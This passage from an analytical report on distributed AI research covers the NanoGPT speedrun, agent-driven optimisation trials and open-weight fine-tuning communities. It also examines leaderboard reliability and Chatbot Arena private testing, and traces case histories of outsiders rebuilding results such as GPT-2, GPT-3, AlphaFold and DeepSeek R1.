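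How much of the work was new is less clear. OpenAI praised one contestant for adding two mechanisms "from scratch", one that blends in the previous token and one that looks up pairs of adjacent tokens, but the speedrun's code already had similar versions of both. OpenAI published only a simple baseline and no result from its own researchers, so we can't tell from the contest whether outsiders did better than an in-house team would have done.

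Recruitment was a stated aim of the contest. The Decoder's *OpenAI turns model compression into a talent hunt* reported that OpenAI planned to hire a small group of junior researchers in June 2026 and might invite the best contestants to interviews. The official terms let the company use entrants' data to consider them for jobs, and afterwards OpenAI described the contest as a "meaningful talent discovery surface". The hope of a job may explain some of the effort, as it did on TopCoder. Recruiting through a contest can also move the strongest distributed contributors into an in-house team, where their next ideas may stay private.

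### AI agents as contestants

AI agents contributed to four of the first 77 speedrun records, each with a human co-contributor. The agents were Hiverge, Locus, Aster and Station, all built specifically for research and optimisation. By the record times Brunborg lists, the four records together cut training time by just under 4%. METR judged the ideas fairly shallow, though not clearly shallower than recent human ones. Station did find a setting that the compiled code had been silently ignoring, which people had missed for months.

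The agents' makers don't usually publish their failures or costs, so METR ran its own trial. It started six AI models from the speedrun's 78th record and spent up to $10,000 on each over five days. Claude Opus 4.8 made training about 1.5% faster and GPT-5.5 about 1% faster. Two older models found no improvements that held up in repeated testing. METR estimates that $10,000 of a person's time would have produced a speedup of about 4%. The agents were competitive with people only for the first few thousand dollars, then ran out of easy improvements.

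METR's software gave each agent 32 chips, and experiments made up 70–90% of the cost, so a cheaper setup would have looked better, though it probably wouldn't have found much more. The speedrun's maintainer judged about 70% of the two best models' ideas good enough to adopt, but described the work as "mostly fiddling with knobs." He rejected others as brittle, including one that stopped training as soon as the loss first reached the target.

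Other groups have had better results. Recursive's *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that the company's automated system cut the record from 79.7 seconds to 77.5 in June. In May, Prime Intellect, which builds tools for open AI development, ran agents on a related contest that counts training steps instead of seconds. After about 10,000 runs, the agents reached the target in 2,930 steps, beating the human record of 2,990. But they struggled to find new ideas and needed fresh human records to keep improving.

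Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, published in August 2026, covers 153 runs across 18 models. The agents had no internet access and started from a baseline of 3,290 steps. The best human entry by then took 2,600 steps.

| Model | Steps needed | Share of the human gain recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 2,726 | 82% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2,920 | 54% |
| Kimi K3 | 2,930 | 52% |
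| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,042 | 36% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 8% |

Fable 5 took nearly nine days. Renting eight H100s from Runpod for that long would cost about $4,200, roughly what each of METR's two contributors had spent on chips for all their records. Prime Intellect's bill was higher because it used a newer chip and also had to pay for the model, but a determined individual could still afford such a run.

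None of the 153 runs produced a fundamentally new method. Nearly all the models found similar ideas, but the better ones tested them more carefully. They repeated borderline experiments, retried ideas that had failed under an earlier recipe, and dropped changes that no longer helped. Some may also have recalled solutions from their training data, since the speedrun's code is public and *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025) had already turned 19 of its records into test problems for agents. METR found signs of this when it started models from an older record.

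Agents therefore seem much better at recovering known gains than at finding new ones, which matches how people made most of their progress in the speedrun. Prime Intellect mentions a test by Intology, the company behind Locus, in which agents given about 2.7 days recovered less than 10% of five months of human progress. The models and time limits differed, so the much higher figure for Fable 5 may reflect newer models, longer runs or an easier starting point.

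The best open-weight model in Prime Intellect's test, Kimi K3, matched Opus 5 but was about 200 steps behind Fable 5. Two runs of the same model typically ended about 54 steps apart after a day, so chance alone is unlikely to explain Fable 5's lead. Distributed contributors who can pay for the strongest closed model currently have a better research assistant than those who must run an open-weight model themselves.

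## Open-weight fine-tuning communities and their leaderboards

Speedrunners train their own small models, but far more people download a company's published model and fine-tune it, often on a single graphics card. In the spring of 2023, a Google engineer argued in an internal memo that these people were overtaking the largest labs. The memo is still the best-known statement of the case for distributed AI research.

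### The "no moat" memo

Patel and Ahmad (2023) published the memo on 4 May in *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*, after somebody shared it on a public chat server. Daniel (2023) identifies its writer as Luke Sernau in *A senior Google engineer just referenced Warren Buffett’s decades-old economic moat theory*. Buffett uses "moat" to mean a lasting advantage that protects a business from competitors.

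Sernau's evidence was a series of events that began on 24 February 2023, when Meta released LLaMA, a family of language models. Meta published the code but not the weights, which somebody leaked within a week.

| Date in 2023 | Event | Who did it |
|---|---|---|
| 3 March | LLaMA's weights leak | Unknown |
| 12 March | LLaMA runs, very slowly, on a Raspberry Pi | An individual |
| 13 March | Alpaca, a version that follows instructions | Stanford researchers |
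| 13 March | A way to repeat Alpaca's training on one gaming card | An individual |
| 18 March | LLaMA runs at a usable speed on a MacBook | An individual |
| 19 March | Vicuna, a chatbot that cost $300 to train | Researchers at several universities |
| 25 March | GPT4All, a chatbot that cost $100 to train | Nomic, a company |
| 28 March | Models in the style of GPT-3, trained from scratch | Cerebras, a chip maker |
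| 3 April | Koala, a chatbot that cost $100 to train | Berkeley researchers |
| 15 April | Open Assistant, a chatbot and its training data | An open project |

Sernau wrote that outsiders were doing with $100 and 13 billion parameters what Google struggled to do with $10 million and 540 billion. He expected quick work on small models to beat slow work on large ones, because each improvement could build on the last, while training a new model from scratch would discard them. He called the best of the outsiders' models "already largely indistinguishable from ChatGPT" and doubted that people would pay for a restricted model when a comparable one was free. He wanted Google to publish the weights of some small models. He thought Meta was the clear winner because outsiders were improving its architecture for free. Patel and Ahmad said they disagreed with the memo.

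The dates measure how quickly people could adapt a finished model, since only Cerebras trained its models from scratch. Individuals made LLaMA cheap to run and fine-tune, while most of the chatbots that Sernau compared with ChatGPT came from university groups and companies.

### Cheap fine-tuning and borrowed answers

Ordinary fine-tuning adjusts every weight in a model, which takes a lot of memory. The memo gave much of the credit for the burst of work to a cheaper method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which Edward Hu and colleagues at Microsoft had published in 2021. LoRA leaves the original weights alone and learns a small correction to them:

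new weights = *W* + *B* × *A*

In the smallest LLaMA, a typical grid of weights *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million numbers. If *B* has 4,096 rows and 8 columns, and *A* has 8 rows and 4,096 columns, together they hold 65,536 numbers, 256 times fewer. But the correction can then change the layer's behavior in only eight independent directions. Sernau noted that people can add several corrections together, so the total change need not be limited to eight. He put the cost of one LoRA fine-tune at about $100 for the most popular model sizes.

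QLoRA, which Tim Dettmers and colleagues at the University of Washington published later in May 2023, also compresses the frozen weights to four bits each. That shrinks a 65-billion-parameter model from 130 gigabytes to about 33, so it fits on a single 48-gigabyte card. The team fine-tuned one in a day and reported that it reached 99.3% of ChatGPT's score on a set of chat questions, with GPT-4 as the judge.

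Fine-tuning also needs examples of good answers, and the quickest source was a closed model. The Stanford team paid OpenAI for about 52,000 examples and made Alpaca for less than $600 in all. The Vicuna team used ChatGPT conversations that people had posted on a public website, and said its model reached 90% of the quality of ChatGPT and Google's Bard. That figure again relied on GPT-4 as the judge, a method even Sernau called suspect.

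### A test of the imitators

*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) tested whether models trained this way had really caught up. Seven of the eight researchers had built Koala, one of the models that Sernau praised. The team fine-tuned models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on between 0.3 and 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's output, most of it from public conversations.

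They then showed pairs of answers to 255 prompts to about 70 paid raters, without saying which model had written each answer. The raters judged about 70% of the imitators' answers as good as ChatGPT's or better. Koala's launch in April had relied on the same kind of evidence, since more than half of its raters had preferred Koala to ChatGPT or seen no difference.

Tests with known answers gave different results. ChatGPT scored 31 on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions. The table shows the scores of the fine-tuned LLaMA models.

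| Training data | 7 billion parameters | 13 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None (LLaMA as released) | 17 | 20 |
| General ChatGPT conversations | 10 | 15 |
| 6,000 ChatGPT examples of similar questions | 22 | 27 |

General imitation widened the larger model's gap to ChatGPT from 11 points to 16, while training on questions like those in the test closed seven points of the original 11-point gap. General imitation did not help on the other benchmarks, for coding and general knowledge, either. Adding more of it made little difference there, but starting from a larger base model helped.

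The raters had mostly been judging style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the model with the most imitation data also used one 81% of the time, compared with 83% for a second ChatGPT answer and 13% for plain LLaMA. Gudibande and colleagues give an example in which the imitator's explanation of a machine-learning method is as well organised as ChatGPT's but completely wrong. A rater who doesn't know the subject can easily miss such errors.

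This weakens Sernau's main claim, because the parity he saw in April 2023 was largely in how answers were presented. However, the study tested only simple methods and base models of at most 13 billion parameters. Gudibande and colleagues also acknowledge that ChatGPT may have been trained on some of the test questions, which would exaggerate its lead. They thought fine-tuning mainly teaches a model to use knowledge it already has, so the base model limits what fine-tuning can achieve.

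### What fine-tuning has added since

By the Berkeley group's account, fine-tuning should bring out more now that base models have improved enormously. A Stanford project from early 2025 fits that prediction. Zemlin (2025) reports in *We Have No Moat* that 26 minutes of training on only 1,000 worked examples, at a cost of $30, turned an open-weight model into a reasoning model that nearly matched OpenAI's o1 on mathematics problems.

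Zemlin runs the Linux Foundation, which promotes open-source software, and he thought the result vindicated the memo. But the base model came from Alibaba and the worked examples from one of Google's models, so the $30 paid only for combining the two companies' work.

Gains from fine-tuning still tend to be limited to tasks similar to the training data. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on mixtures with different shares of data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on models' answers. Raising the share of Arena data from 0% to 70% increased the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from similar prompts, from 23.5% to 49.9%. The same data did little to improve results on other tasks.

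Fine-tuning can also make a model worse, even when the model's own developer does it. When Hugging Face tested Meta's Llama 3 70B on difficult science questions, the base version scored 19.67 and the chat version 4.92, on a scale where guessing earns zero. Chat versions of other models sometimes did considerably worse at mathematics than their base versions, apparently because they had become too wordy.

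The ARC results are still the strongest evidence that outsiders add something, but they cover only one kind of puzzle. Hugging Face (2026) writes that fine-tuning often narrows the gap between small models and frontier ones, but gives no measurements. A forecaster can expect fast, cheap gains on a narrow task, but the evidence that community fine-tunes raise a model's general ability is much weaker.

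### How a public leaderboard wore out

For a while, open-weight leaderboards seemed to offer plenty of evidence on how fast distributed AI research moves. Hugging Face opened its Open LLM Leaderboard in 2023, after its staff struggled to reproduce developers' published scores. Anyone could submit an open-weight model, and Hugging Face would test it on the same questions as the others. By June 2024 it had tested about 7,500 models.

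The leaderboard's test questions were public, and some had ended up in popular fine-tuning datasets. According to Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again*, this contamination particularly affected GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. On other tests, models had reached the human baseline, so further gains revealed little. A technical fault also lowered the GSM8K scores of many wordy models.

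Even without contamination, the top score on such a leaderboard exaggerates progress. GSM8K has 1,319 test questions, so the score of a model with a true accuracy of 60% has a standard deviation of about 1.35 percentage points. If 1,000 people submit equally good variants whose scores are independent, the best should score about 4.4 points above the true accuracy. Variants of one base model tend to make the same mistakes, which makes the effect smaller, but a record set by a point or two could easily be luck.

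Hugging Face replaced all the tests on its leaderboard in June 2024. Some models moved by as many as 59 places, according to *Challenging Human-Level Models*. All of the new top ten came from companies, but Hugging Face had started with a hand-picked list, so many community models had not yet been tested. Hugging Face also noted that people made little use of many of the models it had tested, even some at the top of the old ranking. Several of these little-used models had gone through more than 20 successive rounds of fine-tuning and merging (combining the weights of different models).

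Sernau had predicted this stacking of small improvements. It raised scores, but the new tests suggest that part of the rise was not real. Hugging Face has since archived the leaderboard, after more than 11,000 evaluations. Estimates of how long the community took to catch up will be too short if they rely on the old scores.

### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena avoids fixed questions altogether. A visitor types a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site converts the votes into ratings on a scale like the one used in chess, where a model that leads another by *D* points should win a share of

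1 / (1 + 10^(−*D*/400))

of their contests. A lead of 100 points means winning 64% of the time.

Singh and colleagues examined two million of these contests between 243 models and found that large companies could test many versions of a model privately and publish only the rating of the one they chose. Meta tested 27 versions before Llama 4, and Google tested ten between January and March 2025, when no academic lab tested any.

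Choosing the best of several noisy ratings inflates the result. Singh and colleagues submitted the same model twice under different names, and it received ratings of 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between the two. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097. They also simulated testing many versions, but their paper reports inconsistent results, with a gain of about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another.

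LMArena's operators disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. They say that any company could test as many versions as capacity allowed, under a policy public since March 2024. They object that the simulation used an arbitrary spread of scores, and they estimate a gain of only 11 points after 50 private tests with 3,000 votes each. They also say that the bias fades as new votes come in after release, and that the difference between the two ratings of the identical model was within the margin of error.

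But the margin of error lets a company raise its score by picking the best of many private versions. The identical models had margins of about 21 points. If those are the usual 95% margins, the standard deviation is a little over 10 points, and the best of 27 identical versions should score about 20 points too high before any new votes arrive. That would turn an even match into a predicted 53% win rate, a small advantage but often enough to gain several places. The programmer Simon Willison complained that the Arena had skipped this point in its first reply, on social media. LMArena later promised to mark a rating as provisional until 2,000 new votes arrive if the company has tested more than ten versions in parallel.

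Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. LMArena replied that open models had 40.9% of the total. But Singh and colleagues count fully open models separately, at 8.9%. Including them brings the estimate for open models to 38.6%, so the two sides nearly agree on the shares but disagree about whether they are fair.

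Both sides have an interest in the outcome. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which submits open-weight models to the Arena, and they disclosed this. The private testing favored large companies, including those that publish weights, such as Meta, which used it most. Hobbyists and university groups mostly didn't use it, so the Arena probably makes their gap to the leading companies look a little wider than it is, whereas the Open LLM Leaderboard made it look narrower.

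### Who modifies models, and whose

A crawl for *Learning From the Best* (2026) found 2,669,509 public model repositories on Hugging Face on 28 February 2026, and the site had 13 million users in 2025. But Hugging Face reports that about half of its models have been downloaded fewer than 200 times, and that the 200 most popular account for 49.6% of all downloads.

Counts of modified models depend heavily on which models qualify. Constellation Research, quoting a Hugging Face report from August 2026, gives 151,448 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen family, with 180 to 210 more appearing each day, and 82,506 derived from Google's models. Fortune (2026) reports Alibaba's own figure of more than 300,000 for Qwen. None of these figures measures how many people are involved, because one person can upload hundreds of variants.

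Many derivatives are not improvements. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, traced family trees across 1.86 million models. One IBM model had 146 descendants. Of the 18 made directly from it, five were fine-tunes and the other 13 were compressed copies, which need fewer computing resources to run but have had no further training.

The same caution applies to the most quoted evidence for a shift of power toward individuals. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) found in *Economies of Open Intelligence* that companies' share of model downloads fell from 69% in 2022 and earlier to 37% in 2025, while individual users' share rose from about 17% to 39%. These figures include image generators, for which hobbyists have made thousands of add-ons in particular artistic styles. Three groups that mainly convert other developers' models into convenient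 formats accounted for over 22% of downloads of recent models.

In *The ATOM Report*, Lambert and Brand (2026) use a stricter count for language models. They exclude converted copies and anything with five or fewer downloads, then group new derivatives by the company whose model they started from. Qwen's share rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026, while Meta's peaked at 44% in August 2024 and fell to 11%. The community therefore depends mostly on one company's releases, even though it looks dispersed when measured by uploaders.

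### How much flows back

Sernau expected the owner of the most popular base model to benefit from the community's improvements. Meta had that position in 2024 and lost it within a year or so, which suggests that thousands of fine-tunes gave it little lasting protection. A LoRA adapter fits only the weights it was trained on, so when a better base model comes out, people have to train new adapters. Hugging Face reports that interest in an open model lasts about six weeks on average.

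Fine-tuners also tend to repeat each other's work. Laufer and colleagues found that two fine-tunes of the same model resemble each other more than either resembles its parent. They compared descriptions, licences and other labels rather than abilities, so this is only indirect evidence of repeated work.

In open-source software, users find bugs and send back fixes that everyone can use. Lambert (2026), in *How open model ecosystems compound*, argues that open AI models have no such feedback loop, and that the developer of a model bears nearly all the cost of improving it. Outsiders also often lack the materials they need to help. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none came with a full account of its training data.

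Labs adopt methods from the open community more readily than weights, as when Moonshot and Zhipu used Muon, which came from the speedrun, in their models. Lambert thinks the most productive exchange is among the Chinese open-weight labs, whose detailed technical reports save the others from repeating failed experiments. He cites estimates that about 80% of the compute behind a leading model goes to research and development and the rest to the final training run, so sharing results could save a lab more compute than sharing a finished model. Closed labs can read the same reports, but Lambert expects them to gain less because they are usually some months ahead.

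## Case histories of outsiders rebuilding a lab's result

Fine-tuners start with a model that someone else has trained, but other outsiders have tried to repeat a lab's work from scratch, using only what the lab published. Their attempts show how long it takes others to reproduce an announced result, and what kind of information helps them do it sooner.

### GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs. It published a paper on the method but released only the smallest of four versions, because it feared people would use the larger ones for fake news, impersonation and spam. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage et al., 2019) describes the staged release that followed. OpenAI released the two middle-sized versions in May and August, and the largest, with 1.5 billion parameters, nine months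 after the announcement.

Students tried to build the largest version of GPT-2 before OpenAI released it. Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, announced his in June. Leahy's *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* (2019) estimates that the work took about 200 hours and cost €600–800. Google lent him the main hardware free for about a week, and it was more powerful than the machine OpenAI had used.

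The two models didn't perform equally well, even though the hardware was equal. Leahy's *Addendum* gives both models' perplexity on three standard texts. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between at each step, so lower is better.

| Test text | GPT-2 | Leahy's model |
|---|---|---|
| WikiText2 | 18.67 | 43.79 |
| LAMBADA | 8.63 | 109.47 |
| Penn Treebank | 36.51 | 202.29 |

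Leahy blamed differences in the training setup. OpenAI's paper left out some settings, including the learning rate schedule, and didn't explain how texts were joined together for training. Leahy had to guess these, and also used a different optimizer because the usual one needed too much memory. He decided not to release the model.

In August 2019, six months after OpenAI announced GPT-2, two master's students at Brown University who had never worked on language models published their own version. In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues report perplexities similar to GPT-2's on most datasets. They valued the computing at about $50,000. Andrej Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2026), estimates that OpenAI's own run cost about $43,000.

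The Brown students had asked OpenAI for missing details without success, but they started from the code of Grover, a similar model from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, and kept nearly all its settings. Those settings probably supplied what the GPT-2 paper lacked, although two attempts are too few to be sure. Solaiman and colleagues conceded that once OpenAI had described GPT-2 and released the smaller versions, withholding the largest could not stop motivated people from replicating it.

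In 2024, Karpathy trained a copy of the largest GPT-2 model in 24 hours for $672, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former Tesla AI Director reproduces GPT-2 in 24 hours for only $672*. By January 2026, a three-hour run costing $73 beat the original's average on 22 tests, partly thanks to improvements from the NanoGPT speedrun. The cost had fallen 600-fold in seven years, or about 2.5-fold a year.

### GPT-3

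OpenAI announced GPT-3 in May 2020. It had 175 billion parameters, over a hundred times as many as GPT-2. OpenAI described the model's design and training settings in detail but did not release the weights. In *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a 2022 Rethink Priorities study, Ben Cottier traced how similar models spread, counting a model as a replication if it had the same design and scored within 2% of the original on the same tests.

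Only Meta's OPT-175B met that standard. Meta published it in May 2022, 23 months after GPT-3, and it scored about 2% lower than GPT-3 on average across 14 tests. Cottier's cost estimates have wide margins of error.

| | GPT-3 | OPT-175B |
|---|---|---|
| Computing for the final training run | $12 million | $1.7 million |
| All computing, including experiments | $49 million | $6 million |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |

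Meta's run was cheaper partly because it used newer chips, which could be up to six times as efficient. Meta could also use public software for training very large models, much of which appeared after GPT-3.

Cottier knew of only one other explicit attempt to replicate GPT-3, by EleutherAI, a volunteer collective. Using computing that a cloud company donated, EleutherAI finished a 20-billion-parameter model in January 2022. The model took about a third as much computation to train as GPT-3 and was weaker. Cottier was 85% confident that in the two years after GPT-3 no academic group, independent group or very small company had built a comparable model on its own.

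The main obstacle to replicating GPT-3 was the price of computing, followed by a shortage of people who had trained large models. Money and experience can each partly make up for a lack of the other. Cottier estimated that with about $10 million for computing, a team of about four with only two years of combined full-time experience training billion-parameter models could have replicated GPT-3. With $2 million, there would have been almost no room for failed runs, and only the top three to seven labs had the staff and hardware to do it.

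DeepMind already had the resources and took only seven months to surpass GPT-3, finishing Gopher in December 2020. It didn't publish the result for another year, so the lag between publications was about 19 months. Google also had the resources but had shown less interest in scaling up language models, and it took about 18 months to surpass GPT-3. Cottier concluded that DeepMind and Google had mainly lacked the insight that such models were so useful and that larger ones would predictably be better.

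Rethink Priorities estimates that publishing every training setting saves a replicator only about 8% of the computing cost, with a plausible range of 1% to 20%. The lack of public training code delayed EleutherAI by perhaps two months and Meta by two weeks. Leahy fared worse, as a few wrong guesses ruined his model. He had borrowed one machine for a week, whereas Meta had the computing power to test its settings and restart a bad run.

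### AlphaZero, in chess and Go

DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself, starting with only the rules. A neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a search program uses both to look ahead. The network then trains on the search's move choices and the results of the games. DeepMind published a preliminary paper in December 2017 and a full one a year later, but never released the trained networks.

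DeepMind used 5,000 of Google's specialised chips (TPUs) to play AlphaZero's training games, which take most of the computing. For Leela Chess Zero, which began in January 2018, volunteers' computers played the games and sent them to a central server that trained the network, as *Information based explanation methods for deep learning agents* (2023) describes. AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, the strongest conventional chess program, after four hours of training, and the volunteers' program took about a year to do the same.

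DeepMind (2018) reported that AlphaZero won 155 games and lost six in a 1,000-game match against Stockfish 8, a score of 57.45% when draws count half. That month a forum tester, Laskos (2018), in *Alphazero news*, found that Leela needed 2.5 times AlphaZero's hardware advantage over Stockfish to do as well. In January 2019 a contributor to another forum thread, *Did 32585 outperform Alpha Zero at TCEC?* (2019), counted 23 wins, four losses and 67 draws for Leela against Stockfish 8, or 60.1%. The standard error over 94 games is about 2.6 points, so the tally suggests that Leela had roughly caught up with AlphaZero but doesn't show that it had moved ahead. The hardware also differed. On this evidence, Leela lagged AlphaZero by about 13 months.

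Leela Chess Zero's *AlphaZero paper, and Lc0 v0.19.1* (2018) lists several wrong guesses that the full AlphaZero paper corrected. The volunteers had trained on the latest 500,000 games when DeepMind used a million, and had kept constant a search parameter that grows as the search goes on. Only DeepMind's pseudocode showed that AlphaZero plays partly random moves for just the first 15 moves of a training game; the paper's text implied that it does so throughout. Most corrections would help only after new networks had trained with them, so they probably contributed little to the January result.

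Leela's developers kept improving their networks after DeepMind had moved on. Monroe and Chalmers (2024), in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, compared networks that choose a move without any search. Their small network was rated 2105, against 1620 for AlphaZero's, and used an eighth of the computation. On the usual rating formula, it would score about 94% of the points against AlphaZero's network, though AlphaZero was seven years old by then.

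Facebook reproduced AlphaZero's approach in Go with ELF OpenGo, which won all 20 of its games against four top professionals. David Wu, who worked at the trading firm Jane Street, then built KataGo, a notable rebuild that took little compute. The table uses the figures from Wu's 2019 paper, *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*.

| System | Developer | Computing for the main run |
|---|---|---|
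| AlphaZero (Go) | DeepMind | 41 TPU-years |
| ELF OpenGo | Facebook | 74 GPU-years |
| KataGo | Wu, on an employer's hardware | 1.4 GPU-years |

KataGo was stronger than ELF OpenGo with about a fiftieth of the computation. The comparison was with ELF because nobody outside DeepMind could play against AlphaZero.

One of Wu's improvements was to vary the depth of search during self-play. The network needs deep searches to learn to choose moves, but it needs many finished games to learn to judge who is winning, so KataGo searched deeply on a random quarter of its turns and quickly on the rest. After the first two days of training, a deep search tried up to 1,000 continuations and a quick one 200, for an average of 400. This produced about two and a half times as many games as searching deeply on every turn would have with the same computing. Wu also trained the network to predict who would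 own each point at the end of the game, which helped it learn where on the board a lost game had gone wrong.

Volunteers later took over much of KataGo's training. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) puts the training of KataGo's newer networks at over 15,000 GPU-days, about 30 times the original run. A more efficient method had let the first success use relatively little computing, but making the networks stronger still took a lot.

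### AlphaFold

In protein structure prediction, an in-house team overtook a dispersed field. Every two years since 1994, researchers have held a contest called CASP, in which groups predict the shapes of proteins from their chemical sequences. The organisers use proteins whose shapes laboratories have measured but not yet published.

DeepMind first entered CASP, the protein structure prediction competition, in 2018 and won. In November 2020 its second system, AlphaFold 2, had a median accuracy of 92 out of 100. The organisers also rank groups by how far their predictions stand above the average. AlphaFold 2 scored 244 on that measure, and the runner-up, David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington, scored 91. Academic groups had tried for decades without producing anything close. However, DeepMind trained its system on a public archive of protein structures that academic laboratories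 had built over those decades.

Baker's laboratory then set out to match AlphaFold 2, which DeepMind had described only in outline. Researchers knew little more than the general type of network and that one trained system went from sequence to structure. The laboratory published RoseTTAFold on 15 July 2021, the same day DeepMind published its full method. On the CASP proteins, RoseTTAFold scored 80.3 for average similarity to the true shape and AlphaFold 2 scored 90.2, according to figures Epoch AI read off a chart. Training took four weeks on 64 graphics cards, about half the computation that AlphaFold 2 needed.

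DeepMind released AlphaFold 2's code and weights with its paper, but not the training code, which anyone who wanted to change the system would need. OpenFold, a project led by academics at Columbia University, supplied training code and in June 2022 released weights about as accurate as AlphaFold 2's, 19 months after the contest and 11 months after the paper. Because biologists could already use the original for free, rebuilding it was less urgent than it had been for Baker's laboratory.

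In May 2024 DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs published a detailed paper on AlphaFold 3, which also predicts how proteins bind to drugs, DNA and other molecules. At first they offered the system only through a website with strict limits. In September a start-up, Chai Discovery, released the weights of its model Chai-1. The company reported that Chai-1 placed 77% of drug-like molecules correctly on a standard test, against 76% for AlphaFold 3. Chai-1 trained for about 30 days on 128 chips, and AlphaFold 3 for about 20 days on 256 of the same kind.

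Researchers at MIT followed in November 2024 with Boltz-1, which companies could also use freely, and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, released Protenix around the same time. A company, a university group and a technology giant had each built a version within about eight months. Their developers chose most of the tests, but in FoldBench, an independent comparison from 2025, AlphaFold 3 was still the most accurate on most tasks.

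The gap between the lab and outsiders has since reopened. In February 2026 Isomorphic Labs reported that a private successor to AlphaFold 3 had more than doubled its accuracy on a hard test with unfamiliar drug molecules. The company published the scores but not the method. Chai Discovery had kept the weights of its second model private in 2025. Companies that openly rebuild a lab's result have the same commercial reasons as the lab to keep the next one private.

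### Reasoning models

On 12 September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, the first reasoning model. The company disclosed that it had used reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good attempts, and that results improved with more training and more thinking time. It kept the rest of the method secret and hid the model's raw reasoning from users.

DeepSeek, a Chinese open-weight lab, published R1 on 20 January 2025, with its weights and a paper on the method. This was 130 days after the preview of OpenAI's o1 and about six weeks after the full version. R1 scored 79.8% on a qualifying exam for the American mathematics olympiad, against 79.2% for o1, but 71.5% on a set of hard science questions, against 75.7%. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took a tenth as much training computation as o1, although Epoch's figure for o1 is speculative.

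DeepSeek's basic recipe is short. The model tries a problem many times, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. With enough repetition, the model starts to reason for longer and correct itself.

OpenAI had not published a paper on how it trained o1, so DeepSeek reached a similar result without one. DeepSeek had published its main training algorithm in February 2024, months before o1. The Allen Institute for AI described training on automatically checkable answers that November, and Moonshot published a reasoning model that used a similar method on the same day as R1. Several groups therefore found similar approaches without a published recipe, though they all released the resulting work after o1, which may have led them to put more effort into it. Epoch AI also reports a rumor that Anthropic had a working version about two weeks after o1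 was announced.

The cheap university projects of early 2025 relied much more on other people's releases. One was s1, the Stanford project that Zemlin cited in support of the "no moat" memo.

| Project | Result | Cost | What it started from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sky-T1 (Berkeley), 10 January 2025 | Close to o1-preview on some mathematics and coding tests | $450 | An Alibaba base model and another Alibaba model's worked answers |
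| TinyZero (Berkeley), late January 2025 | Learned to search and check its work on a number puzzle | Under $30 | A small Alibaba base model and DeepSeek's published method |
| s1 (Stanford), 31 January 2025 | Close to o1 on some mathematics tests | About $30 | An Alibaba base model and worked answers from a Google model |

Of these three projects, only TinyZero tested R1's method, and it did so within days of R1's release, on a single kind of puzzle. Its speed is evidence that the published method worked and was easy to follow. The other two projects trained on a stronger model's answers, as many groups later did with R1's. One of them, Sky-T1, came out before R1, so R1's release can't explain it. None of the three is evidence that a university could have discovered R1's method for $450.

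### What shortened the lag

News that something works can be enough for a rival with the money and staff to rebuild it, partly because the news lowers the risk of trying. Suppose a project costs $10 million and would be worth $30 million if it succeeded. At a 20% chance of success it is worth $6 million on average, so a sensible manager turns it down. If a competitor's announcement raises the chance to 70%, the same project is worth $21 million. Researchers also learn from the announcement which of many ideas to work on, and it sets off the "four minute mile" effect that Epoch AI describes.

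For GPT-3, Cottier estimated in a Rethink Priorities study that another group would have taken about six months to make the same discovery if OpenAI had not published its papers, with a plausible range of one to 18 months. Cottier ranked publicity about GPT-3's abilities as the factor that most sped up later models, ahead of donated computing and public software. OpenAI seems to have delayed its GPT-3 paper by about four months and DeepMind its Gopher paper by about nine, partly to slow others down.

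Public knowledge of a result did little to help groups without computing power. EleutherAI knew as much about GPT-3 as DeepMind did, and more by 2022, but couldn't afford to train a model that large.

A detailed paper helps most late in a rebuild, when the system works but performs worse than the original. RoseTTAFold's builders had only an outline of AlphaFold 2 and finished ten points below it. OpenFold's builders had the full description and matched it. Leahy and the Brown students both worked from the GPT-2 paper, but the Brown students came much closer because they also had a second, better documented model to copy. The AlphaFold 3 rebuilds, which followed a detailed paper, were quick. Published details probably help small groups more, since they can't afford the experiments needed to work them out.

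Once a system's weights are released, people who only want to use it don't have to wait for a rebuild, so people rebuild it for other reasons. After AlphaFold 2 became free to download, people rebuilt it so they could modify it. After R1's release, small groups could start from a working reasoning model and study it, so the time they took doesn't measure how long they would have needed to make the original discovery.

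### Rebuilds that leave no trace

All these cases are famous, and famous results are more likely both to appear on a list like this one and to attract people who rebuild them. Less famous results may take far longer to be rebuilt, or nobody may try. The attempt to reproduce Google's eye-disease system fell short, and we know this because the people who tried published their negative result, which few people do. Leahy's failure became public only because he announced his result before evaluating it carefully.

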